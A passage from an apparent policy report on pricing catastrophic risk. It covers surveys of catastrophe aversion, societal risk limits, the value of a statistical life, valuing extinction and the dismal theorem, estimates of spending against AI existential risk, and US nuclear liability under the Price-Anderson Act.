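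Other studies mostly agree. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984), more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person to reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300, even though, according to Rheinberger and Treich, reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. In a study of traffic safety, Carlsson and colleagues found the same preference among the Swedish public, but about 40% of public administrators took each side and 20% were indifferent.

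Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 favour accepting the more catastrophic risk, three favour avoiding it, and three are mixed. This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In one of the 13, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Dividing it equally left everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving it all to half of them left that half with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. All but one respondent divided it equally. This counts as accepting the more catastrophic risk because equal division makes very high death tolls more likely, but only slightly. The standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. The respondents' judgments of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so they were probably thinking about fairness rather than the size of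 the death toll.

The wording of a question can also reverse the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody but would otherwise save nobody. When people read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but 78% chose the gamble when they read the same outcomes as deaths. Druckman later gave both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain programme.

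The three results on the other side have weaknesses too. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion to large accidents among French public administrators, but they asked only 22, all senior officials responsible for local safety. Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to spare 100 people from each facing a 1-in-100 chance of death, and 100 of 118 respondents said yes. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred letting the 100 people face the risk. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents that would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people, because respondents considered the size of the accident but not its probability. People who ignore probability will rank the larger accident as worse whether or not they think deaths are worse when they happen together.

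In one of his own studies, on road accidents, Rheinberger modelled how bad people consider an accident with *N* deaths as *N*^*a*. If *a* is 1, every death counts equally, and if it is higher, deaths count for more when they happen together. He estimated *a* at 0.84, which makes an accident with six deaths about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths. Participants told him that the authorities were to blame for repeated small accidents, whereas a rare large one was bad luck. Another explanation is that people are numb to large numbers. They can picture one death but barely notice the difference between 5,000 and 5,001.

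Most of these studies concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all of them use hypothetical scenarios. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that society should give a 1-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths, although the expected toll is the same. He worries that many people would give it the lowest priority. Losing about two-thirds of the American population would also destroy the hospitals, courts and food supplies that the survivors depend on. A full estimate of the expected harm should include this damage, so it doesn't justify adding a premium.

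### What an accident reveals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reject any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because an accident is also a signal of future trouble, and how worrying that signal is need not depend on how many people died.

The effect can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the experts put a plant's yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and half put it at 1 in 100. If a disaster happens in the first year, the pessimists are almost certainly right, and the best estimate rises from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100. If 50 plants have the same design and a typical disaster would kill 300 people, the expected toll rises from about 76 deaths a year to about 149, even if the first disaster killed only one worker.

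Fear of this kind is a reasonable response to evidence, but the danger existed before the accident revealed it. If a yearly charge on the other 49 plants already covers their expected harm, regulators should raise it to match the new estimate of the probability of an accident. A further penalty because the accident was alarming would charge for the same future deaths twice.

Experts and the public often draw different conclusions from an accident. Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, argue that people tend to treat a sufficiently small probability as zero until a disaster happens, and then overestimate the probability and consequences of the next one. Engineers tend to repair the particular fault and keep their original assumption. For example, after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission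 ordered better fire protection but rejected the argument that the fire showed reactor cores could overheat. It continued to exclude an overheated core from its licensing tests because it assumed the emergency cooling system would work.

People who overestimate the probability of a disaster may seem averse to catastrophe when they are not. If the public believed that the catastrophic firm's yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, it would pay $10 billion a year to remove a risk whose expected harm is $1 billion, even if it had no special dislike of large losses. Krupnick and colleagues (1993), in *The external costs of nuclear power*, say that lay and expert assessments of accident risk differ widely. They argue that the usual damage estimates wrongly leave out both lay perceptions and individual aversion to risk. Risk aversion is a preference, whereas lay perceptions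 of risk are beliefs, which can be wrong. For example, *Perceived probabilities and aversion to disaster* (2015) points out that most people asked to choose the more dangerous of two reactors pick the one with a "1 in 10,000" chance of an accident over the one with a probability of 0.0001, though the numbers are identical.

We therefore need to know what an estimate counts as "risk aversion". CE Delft's *The external costs of nucleair power* estimates that a plant's uninsured accident risks cost several million euros a year without risk aversion, and that including it could make the cost dozens of times higher. A multiplier that large could reflect the severity of the losses, a dislike of many deaths at once, or an overestimate of the probability of an accident. A survey of what people would give up to reduce catastrophic risk from AI would have the same problem. Unless the researchers told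 respondents the probability and the average number of deaths, a large answer might mean only that respondents think disaster is likely.

### Safety limits that give large accidents extra weight

Some regulators have nevertheless built an aversion to large accidents into their rules. In 1975 the NRC said that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, more severe ones, even when the small accidents did much more harm in total. Engineers draw the limits as a line on a chart of death tolls against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and a plant passes if its risk stays below the line.

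The steepness of the line determines how much weight a large accident gets. If the permitted frequency is proportional to 1/*N*, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and every death counts equally. Under the Dutch criterion the permitted frequency is

*F(N)* = 0.001 / *N*²,

so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. For a plant that could have only one size of accident, the limits work out as follows.

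| Deaths in the accident | Permitted frequency per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit | Weight of each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 100 |

A death in a 1,000-death accident therefore counts 100 times as much as a death in a 10-death accident, and the whole accident counts 10,000 times as much. None of the surveys of public attitudes supports a weight that rises this steeply.

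*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) describes a 1987 document in which the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, compared several risks that the country already seemed to accept. The industrial installations at Canvey Island had about a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. The predicted yearly chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also roughly 1 in 1,000. The regulator inferred from these figures that society wanted the yearly risk of a major accident to be below 1 in 1,000, and if possible below 1 in 5,000.

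At 1,500 deaths, the Dutch formula would permit a frequency of only about 1 in 2 billion a year, which is about 450,000 times stricter than the Canvey Island figure of 1 in 5,000. The true difference is smaller, because the Canvey Island figure covers a whole group of installations and counts casualties rather than deaths. Still, the British benchmarks describe risks people had already tolerated, while the Dutch formula squares the death toll to deliberately treat large accidents as disproportionately bad.

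After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which caused surprisingly few immediate deaths, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a guideline that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be no more than 1 in a million per year. Its existing target covered the risk of prompt death to people living near a plant, and officials feared that that target alone would permit too many accidents. The NRC thus became stricter about disasters without giving extra weight to deaths that happen together.

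Limits of this kind can also fail a plant that has fewer expected deaths than one they pass, because a plant fails if its risk exceeds the limit at any accident size. Suppose one plant can only have accidents that kill 10 people, at a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. It fails because it exceeds the Dutch limit by 10%, and its expected deaths are 0.00011 a year. Another plant could have accidents of every size from 10 deaths to 1,000, with its risk 1% below the limit throughout. It passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.00019 a year. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis.

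A charge for a large accident would be enormous if courts or regulators set it in proportion to the square of the death toll. Rheinberger and Treich give about $8 million as the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. At that value, the charge for 1,000 deaths would be $8 trillion, compared with $8 billion without the squaring.

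### Should law follow public attitudes?

Several researchers think it is a mistake to give large accidents any extra weight. Linnerooth-Buyer cites Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, who want governments to save as many lives as they can with the money available, and Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who call this a moral obligation. If preventing an ordinary death is valued at $8 million, a regulator who weights some deaths 100 times as heavily will spend up to $800 million to prevent one of them, enough to save 100 other people at $8 million each.

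Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, argues that nobody can consistently value both sharing risks fairly and avoiding large accidents. Suppose 1,000 people each face an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of death. One death is expected, and there is about an 8% chance of three or more. If instead two of them each faced a 50% chance and the rest faced none, one death would still be expected, but three would be impossible. Almost everyone prefers to share the risk, even though that makes a higher toll possible.

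Linnerooth-Buyer replies that this follows only if the number of deaths is all people care about. She agrees that a dislike of many deaths at once is open to moral objection, because it seems to value people more if they die together, but she separates it from a dislike of having one's fate decided collectively. A thousand drivers each run their own risk and have some influence over it, whereas a thousand people living beside a chemical plant depend on a single event they cannot control and on managers they may not trust. Someone can object to being in that situation and still count every death equally.

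She also denies that the public's errors disqualify its preferences. Economists count what shoppers will pay for detergent without asking whether they judge it correctly, and experts have biases too. She doesn't accept that a government is to blame for every life it could have saved by spending differently, since almost all public spending could have gone to saving lives. Still, she doesn't think every preference should count. A man who kills every spider he sees may oppose a policy of exterminating them, and officials already disregard preferences based on racial prejudice. Somebody has to decide which fears are reasonable, and in a bitter dispute people may not trust the agency that decides.

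American courts considered this question in a dispute over radioactive waste. New York City banned large shipments from its roads in 1976, and a federal rule later overrode the ban. One study estimated that the worst credible accident had about a 1 in a million chance of happening and would kill some 1,800 people, nearly all through later cancers. The expected toll was therefore about 0.002 deaths, but the study left out sabotage, which another report crudely estimated could cause up to a million cancer deaths. Judge Abraham Sofaer sided with the city, holding that some consequences are so grave that they matter however unlikely they are. An appeals court reversed his decision because the Department of Transportation had not abused its discretion in treating the risk as insignificant. The ruling allowed the agency to disregard the public's aversion to large disasters, without deciding that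 the aversion was irrational.

Scholars also disagree about whether governments worry too much or too little about disasters. Sunstein argues that rich countries spend too much on dreaded but unlikely events because politicians respond to public fear, while the judge Richard Posner observes that they neglect catastrophic risks. Rheinberger and Treich think both can be right. People overestimate rare events they can easily picture, such as plane crashes, and ignore those nobody has experienced. Public pressure may therefore be weakest before the first disaster of its kind and excessive just after it. *Dimming Hopes for Nuclear Power*, an analysis of Finnish surveys, identifies two harms from misperceived nuclear risk: people's needless anxiety, and the electricity lost when governments refuse or delay licences. Better information might reduce both harms more cheaply than a higher charge on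 the plant.

Linnerooth-Buyer argues that policy should respect informed preferences, but this doesn't support a catastrophe premium if most people prefer to prevent small accidents. The answers about the Underground fit her other argument better, since people wanted more protection where they had less control and somebody else was responsible. Bystanders killed in an AI disaster would be in that position, but so would a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A charge based on this preference would therefore raise the payment for each death equally.

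## How can harm be priced when money cannot repair it or it has no known limit?

A charge that treats every death alike still needs a price for a single death, which can be based on either insuring the victim or deterring the injurer. The insurance amount is the cover people would choose for themselves if they could buy it at a fair rate. The deterrence amount depends on how much it was worth to prevent the harm. The two amounts are equal for a burnt warehouse, but for a death the deterrence amount can be many times the insurance amount.

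After the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed eleven workers and spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, distinguished losses that make money more useful to the victim from losses that don't. People buy insurance to have money when an extra dollar is most useful. A fire leaves a warehouse owner short of money, so full cover makes sense. Some injuries don't make money more useful. If back pain stops someone from skiing, they have one less thing to spend money on, and they might rather have the money while they are healthy. A dead person can't spend it. Life insurance therefore mostly replaces income that dependants would lose, and people don't buy cover against grief.

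People will pay a good deal to reduce their chance of dying. The amount a group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members is called the value of a statistical life. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, put it at about $9 million, a figure they take from Viscusi's 2011 work. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

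Official values of a statistical life have risen with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012, and its March 2026 update gives $14.2 million for 2025. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives almost the same central value, $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

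### One wrongful death

Suppose a firm's carelessness kills a 40-year-old woman who earned $70,000 a year and spent $20,000 of it on herself. Her family loses $50,000 a year for the 25 years she would have gone on working, which is worth about $870,000 today at 3% interest. Medical and funeral bills add $30,000. The insurance sum is about $900,000, while the deterrence sum is $14.2 million, almost 16 times as much.

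The firm's precautions depend on which sum it expects to pay. If a $5,000 repair would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of this death, the repair was worth $14,200 to society. But a firm that expects to pay $900,000 saves only $900 by making the repair, so it won't fix the fault. Charging the firm the other $13.3 million as well makes the repair worthwhile for it. This charge is not a premium for catastrophe, because the woman's life was part of the harm.

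The firm's incentive is the same whoever receives the $13.3 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would have the firm pay it to the US Treasury, because they think victims should receive roughly the amount of insurance they would have bought, and the family in this example has already received that. They treat environmental damage similarly. Paying millions of Americans for the loss of sea turtles would not bring the turtles back, so the oil company should restore the Gulf for as long as restoration is worth its cost, then pay the government for the remaining loss.

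The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey makes a related proposal in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003). She argues that part of what American courts award as punitive damages is really compensation for harm to people outside the lawsuit. She would pay these "societal damages" to those people or, where the harm is too diffuse, to a public fund. Several states already take a share of punitive awards, and Indiana takes 75%. The $13.3 million doesn't fit her category exactly, because it measures the dead woman's own loss rather than harm to others, but it could also go to a public fund.

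Sending the money to the state gives the family and the firm a reason to settle privately. The family expects $900,000 from a trial and the firm expects to pay $14.2 million, so both do better with a $3 million settlement, and the Treasury gets nothing. To prevent this, the state would have to approve settlements or bring its own claim.

A disaster that kills thousands can also exhaust the firm's money. A firm and its insurers with $50 billion between them could pay the deterrence sum for only about 3,500 deaths, or the insurance sum for about 55,000. If the Treasury's claim ranked equally with the families' claims, it would take 94% of the money and leave most of the families' losses unpaid. The families should therefore be paid first. This would not weaken deterrence, since the firm loses everything either way.

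### Is extinction worth $80 quadrillion?

The obvious way to extend this method to human extinction is to multiply eight billion people by $10 million, which gives $80 quadrillion, or roughly 800 years of world output. Some proposals for punitive damages against AI developers depend on a figure like this.

The first difficulty is that $10 million is a value for a rich country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds that the value of a statistical life rises roughly in proportion to income. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world as a whole, in 2022 dollars. At the world figure, eight billion lives come to about $22 quadrillion. The world figure is lower because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, and some would object to any calculation in which a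 poor person's death counts for less. The OECD accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries, such as climate policy.

A more basic difficulty is that the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. At a value of $10 million, a person would pay $10 to remove a 1-in-a-million chance of death and $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance, but would have to pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 chance. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that $100,000 is more than a year's output per person even in the United States (about $85,000), but adds that the payment protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, so a person could spread it over many years. The calculation fails for certain death, because nobody can pay more than they own to avoid it, and many people would refuse any sum to accept it, since they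 would not be alive to spend the money.

The figure of $80 quadrillion for extinction is useful only when multiplied by a small probability, since nobody would pay or accept that price for extinction itself. If an activity has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, its expected harm is $80 billion a year, or $10 for each person alive, which most people could pay. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $800 trillion a year, several times everything the world produces. That is enough to show that the risk is intolerable, but the exact figure is not meaningful.

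The figure may also be too low for people now alive. Surveys and wage studies estimate what people would give up to reduce their own risk of death when their children, friends and country would survive them. In an extinction, they would lose these too.

### Do people who do not yet exist count?

The $80 quadrillion figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and how to count them is mostly a philosophical question. One view is that they do not count, because someone who never exists has lost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected in 1984 that this gives too little weight to the last few deaths. It implies that a war that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everybody, though only the second would end human history. Parfit thought the difference between those two wars was far greater than the difference between the first war and peace.

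If future people count as much as present ones, they make up almost all of the estimated loss. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers whose books Jones cites, stress that trillions of people could still be born. Counting just one trillion of them at $10 million each adds $10 quintillion, 125 times the total for everyone now alive.

Economists often discount future welfare, which lowers the total. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued and each year's delay reduced the weight of a life by 1%, all future generations together would count as about 13 billion people. At 0.1%, they would count as about 130 billion. There is no agreed rate, and many philosophers reject discounting people merely because they live later.

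Governments may not need to resolve this. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They also think the argument based on future people's interests is too demanding for a democracy to act on, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

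These choices make an enormous difference to the yearly charge. The table applies each one to an activity with a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction. Richard Posner used the smallest value in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* and considered it conservative.

| Value placed on extinction | Total | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's figure | $600 trillion | $600 million |
| Eight billion people at the OECD's world value | $22 quadrillion | $22 billion |
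| Eight billion people at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |
| Eight billion people at the current US value | $114 quadrillion | $114 billion |
| A trillion future people as well, at $10 million | $10 quintillion | $10 trillion |

### Losses with no known limit

Extinction is a definite outcome, but for many risks nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. Past disasters are a poor guide because their sizes have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to make up much of the average. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States before 2001 killed 168 people, while the attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000. North America's largest oil spill released 9 million barrels, almost twice as much as Deepwater Horizon. Human heights, by contrast, have thin tails, so the tallest person alive is nowhere near twice as tall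 as the second tallest.

Planners who rely on past events to estimate the worst case can be badly wrong. In 2002 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant raised its estimate of the largest possible tsunami to between 17.7 and 18.7 feet. The wave that struck in 2011 was 47 feet high. A former director of the plant said, "We can only work on precedent, and there was no precedent."

An average calculated from past harm will usually be too low, because most records don't contain the rare event that accounts for much of the true average. Ten years of AI use without a disaster would be weak evidence that the expected harm was small.

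If the distribution of losses has a fat enough tail, the expected loss is infinite. Suppose the yearly chance of losing at least $1 billion is 1 in 10, the chance of losing at least $10 billion is 1 in 100, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times rarer. Each tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion or $10 billion to $100 billion, then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit if losses have no maximum. In practice, the expected loss is finite because a disaster can't destroy more wealth than exists.

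### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that risk aversion can make the total infinite again, even though nobody can lose more than everything they have. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose future consumption follows a bell curve, but people have too little data to know how wide it is. They have to average over narrow and wide curves, and the wide ones make extreme outcomes more likely. Under standard assumptions, the average is a distribution with fatter tails than any single bell curve. More data makes the tails matter less, but no finite amount makes them thin.

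If *g*, the measure of risk aversion introduced earlier, is 1 or more, the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Worse outcomes are also rarer, so the expected loss is finite only if their probability falls fast enough to offset the growing harm.

In the table below, each disaster leaves people with a tenth of what the previous one left them and is a tenth as likely. The last three columns show how much each outcome adds to the expected loss, in years of normal consumption.

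| Consumption left for a year | Yearly chance | Added loss, *g* = 1.4 | Added loss, *g* = 2 | Added loss, *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.010 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 330,000 |

When *g* is 1.4, each deeper disaster adds less than the one before, and the total settles at about 0.0056 years of consumption, or two days. When *g* is 2, each row adds about 0.01, so the total grows without limit. When *g* is 4, each row adds 100 times as much as the previous one. Yet in every column, people lose on average only about 0.1% of a year's consumption. In general, if a tenfold deeper fall is 10^*k* times rarer, the expected loss is infinite once *g* reaches 1 + *k*.

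Weitzman's assumptions are harsher than those in the table. He applied the fat-tailed distribution to the logarithm of consumption, so each further tenfold fall in consumption eventually becomes only slightly rarer than the last. Any *g* above 1 then makes the expected loss infinite. His formal result was that there is no upper limit on how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in the future.

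### The objections, and the cap

William Nordhaus, an economist who models climate policy, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and disastrous outcomes have to remain likely enough as it does. A society that accepted the first condition would give up nearly everything to remove even a minute chance of losing all consumption, and no society behaves like that. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make the same point about individuals: "No loss carries a weight of minus infinity." People risk their own and their families' lives by driving to a recreational event, which would make no sense if death were infinitely bad.

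Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in 2011 that when there is a limit on how bad an outcome can be, a fat-tailed risk doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin-tailed one, because the right amount also depends on the rest of the distribution, the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion. Also, if climate change, pandemics and AI each had an infinite expected loss, the theorem would imply spending everything on each of them. Pindyck and Ian Martin later showed that policymakers have to consider such threats together, because the amount worth paying to avert one depends on the others.

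The table gives a reason to distrust the formula at extremes. With *g* at 4, living for one year on a tenth of normal consumption is as bad as losing 333 years of consumption. Jones calculates that a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption. Under the formula, a year of severe poverty is therefore nearly twice as bad as death, which few people would accept.

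The usual way to avoid an infinite expected loss is to cap the worst loss. If nothing that happens to a person can be worse than death, no row in the table can count for more than 180 years of consumption, and the expected loss becomes finite. Anyone who thinks the worst outcomes would also prevent future generations from existing has to raise the cap.

| Worst loss allowed, per person now alive | Expected loss, *g* = 2 | Expected loss, *g* = 4 |
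|---|---|---|
| 180 years of consumption (own death) | 0.021 years | 0.20 years |
| 540 years (adding one future generation, valued at twice as much) | 0.025 years | 0.39 years |
| 22,700 years (adding a trillion future people) | 0.041 years | 2.9 years |
| No cap | Infinite | Infinite |

Raising the cap more than a hundredfold only doubles the answer at *g* = 2, but multiplies it by 14 at *g* = 4. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist and used one based on something like the value of a statistical life. His point was that the answer may depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to estimate. The critics' objections rule out infinite spending, but they don't rebut that point.

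### What a penalty needs

An infinite sum is no use for setting damages or a fee. Infinity multiplied by 1 in 1,000 is the same as infinity multiplied by 1 in a billion, so a developer that made its system a million times safer would still owe the same amount. Such a charge would ban the activity and reward no safety improvement short of removing the risk entirely. A finite value rewards smaller improvements, because halving the risk halves the charge.

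How much the developer pays depends largely on that finite value. For the activity with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the expected harm ranged from $600 million to $10 trillion a year depending only on the value chosen. A judge has no good basis for choosing within that range, and two judges could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A legislature or regulator could instead publish one value for every case, much as agencies publish a value of a statistical life. That value would still be a political choice, but developers would know it in advance.

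Officials can also avoid choosing by leaving the harm out. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that the agency cited uncertainty in the estimates. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits, according to ABC News (2026). Viscusi told Carrier Management (2026) that using a zero value was "unprecedented", and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes the agency's reasons as unsupported. Estimates for catastrophic AI risk are far more uncertain than those for air pollution, so a regulator that left out harms because they were uncertain would charge AI developers nothing for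 their worst risks.

### Sunstein's principle and Posner's division

Sunstein and Posner have each proposed a way to decide about catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown. Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle has two versions. In the modest version, regulators take full account of the expected harm from a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. In the stronger version, they also pay what amounts to a collective risk premium, spending more than the expected harm to gain a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance.

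Sunstein adds that regulators must count what the precautions cost and any new dangers they create. He rejects the simpler rule of avoiding every serious risk, because inaction is often risky too and the rule would then forbid every option. Forgoing AI, for example, could mean forgoing cures for diseases. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduced mortality. Regulators applying Sunstein's principle must still judge how large the margin of safety should be, and he offers no formula.

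Posner divides a government's yearly spending on preventing a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost. The result is roughly the yearly probability at which that spending would be justified. If experts think the true probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little.

Suppose the world spent $1 billion a year on preventing extinction from AI (an invented figure). If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a 1 in 80 million chance of it each year would justify this spending. At Posner's value of $600 trillion, the chance would have to be 1 in 600,000. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even 5% spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 300 times the chance required at Posner's value. Either value would therefore justify the spending,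 so the choice between them matters little in this case.

The method assumes that the spending would remove all of the risk. If $1 billion a year removed only 1% of it, the implied probability would be 100 times higher. At Posner's value of extinction, that probability would be 1 in 6,000, not far below the survey's estimate. Low spending can mean that a government ignores a danger, or that nobody has found an effective way to reduce it. Posner's division also includes no premium for large losses. It can show that a society spends less than the expected harm would justify, but not whether the society should spend more than that amount.

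### How much prevention is worth buying?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what share of output would be worth spending to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, taking into account how effective the spending would be. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and reasons that many experts think AI could be at least as dangerous over the next decade.

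His model has a one-off risk at the end of a fixed period. The main version assumes:

- a 1% chance of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on prevention;
- that spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and that a full year's output would eliminate half of that half;
- that a life is worth $10 million, *g* is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces the figure to 8.3%. It falls to 5.9% if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%.

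Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs but zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high for the risks he assumes. At the average American's consumption of $56,000 a year, spending 15.8% for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. It would lower their chance of dying in an extinction by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation in the March 2025 version of the model appears to include the cost of only one year's spending. If it included all ten years, the best response to a 1% risk under the main assumptions would be to spend nothing, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded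 about 2.4%.

With that correction, Jones's percentages apply to risks ten times as large. The best response would be to spend 8.3% of output a year if the chance of extinction is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. The two median estimates in the survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%, so very large spending is still justified for anyone who accepts them. It is not justified at the 1% risk Jones uses as his baseline, unless prevention works better than he assumes or future generations are given substantial weight.

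## Did nuclear power law charge a premium for catastrophe?

Governments first had to price a possible industrial catastrophe in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear reactors but no insurer would cover the worst accident. Most governments responded by capping reactor operators' liability, so operators usually have to pay less than the full expected harm. Economists later estimated what a premium for catastrophe would have been, and their estimates range from about a tenth of the expected cost to dozens of times that cost.

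### Who pays after a reactor accident

Nuclear liability laws are similar around the world. The plant operator is liable even if it was careful, and victims can claim only from the operator, not from the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The operator must carry insurance. Many countries cap the operator's liability, and the state may pay some of the remaining damages.

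Most of these rules come from two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960, which mainly covers western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963. A 2004 revision of the Paris Convention raised the amount an operator must be able to pay to at least €700 million, which CE Delft considers tiny beside the damage from a major accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *What is the cost of a reactor accident?* reports an expert group's similar finding that the conventions and national laws do not fully provide for the operator to pay for all the consequences, though people may expect this.

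The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches a similar result less directly. State law determines who is liable, but the operator's insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else victims might sue. If regulators declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they took reasonable care.

The money comes in layers. The table uses July 2025 figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

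| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the damaged site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion. The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and in instalments. When the maximum was about $121 million per reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could collect no more than about $19 million of it in any year, so collecting the full sum would have taken more than six years.

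The second layer gives the owner of a dangerous plant little reason to make it safer. As the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, the bill is divided equally among the large reactors, so the owner of a reactor that melts down pays no more than the owner of any other. In an accident that cost the public $100 billion, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay about $166 million, or 0.17% of the harm, and its insurers another $500 million. The owner would also lose the reactor, which may be a stronger incentive. Sharing the bill does give every owner a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

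American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, so residents cannot buy their own protection. The price of private insurance therefore sets no limit on what they would pay to avoid the risk. Unless Congress acts, they bear any losses that the $16.3 billion does not cover.

### Punitive damages and the Silkwood case

In 1988, Congress amended the Act to bar courts from awarding punitive damages against anyone for whom the federal government has to pay under an indemnity agreement. This stops taxpayers from paying for someone else's punishment. The rule mainly protects contractors at federal nuclear sites. It also matters for reactors below 100 megawatts, whose liability is capped at $560 million, of which the government covers up to $500 million.

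Private insurers and other reactor owners, rather than the government, pay for an accident at a large commercial reactor, so the 1988 rule does not plainly forbid punitive damages. But the Act's cap applies to all legal liability from an accident. If a disaster used up the fund, punitive damages could not increase the total paid and would leave less of the $16.3 billion for compensation.

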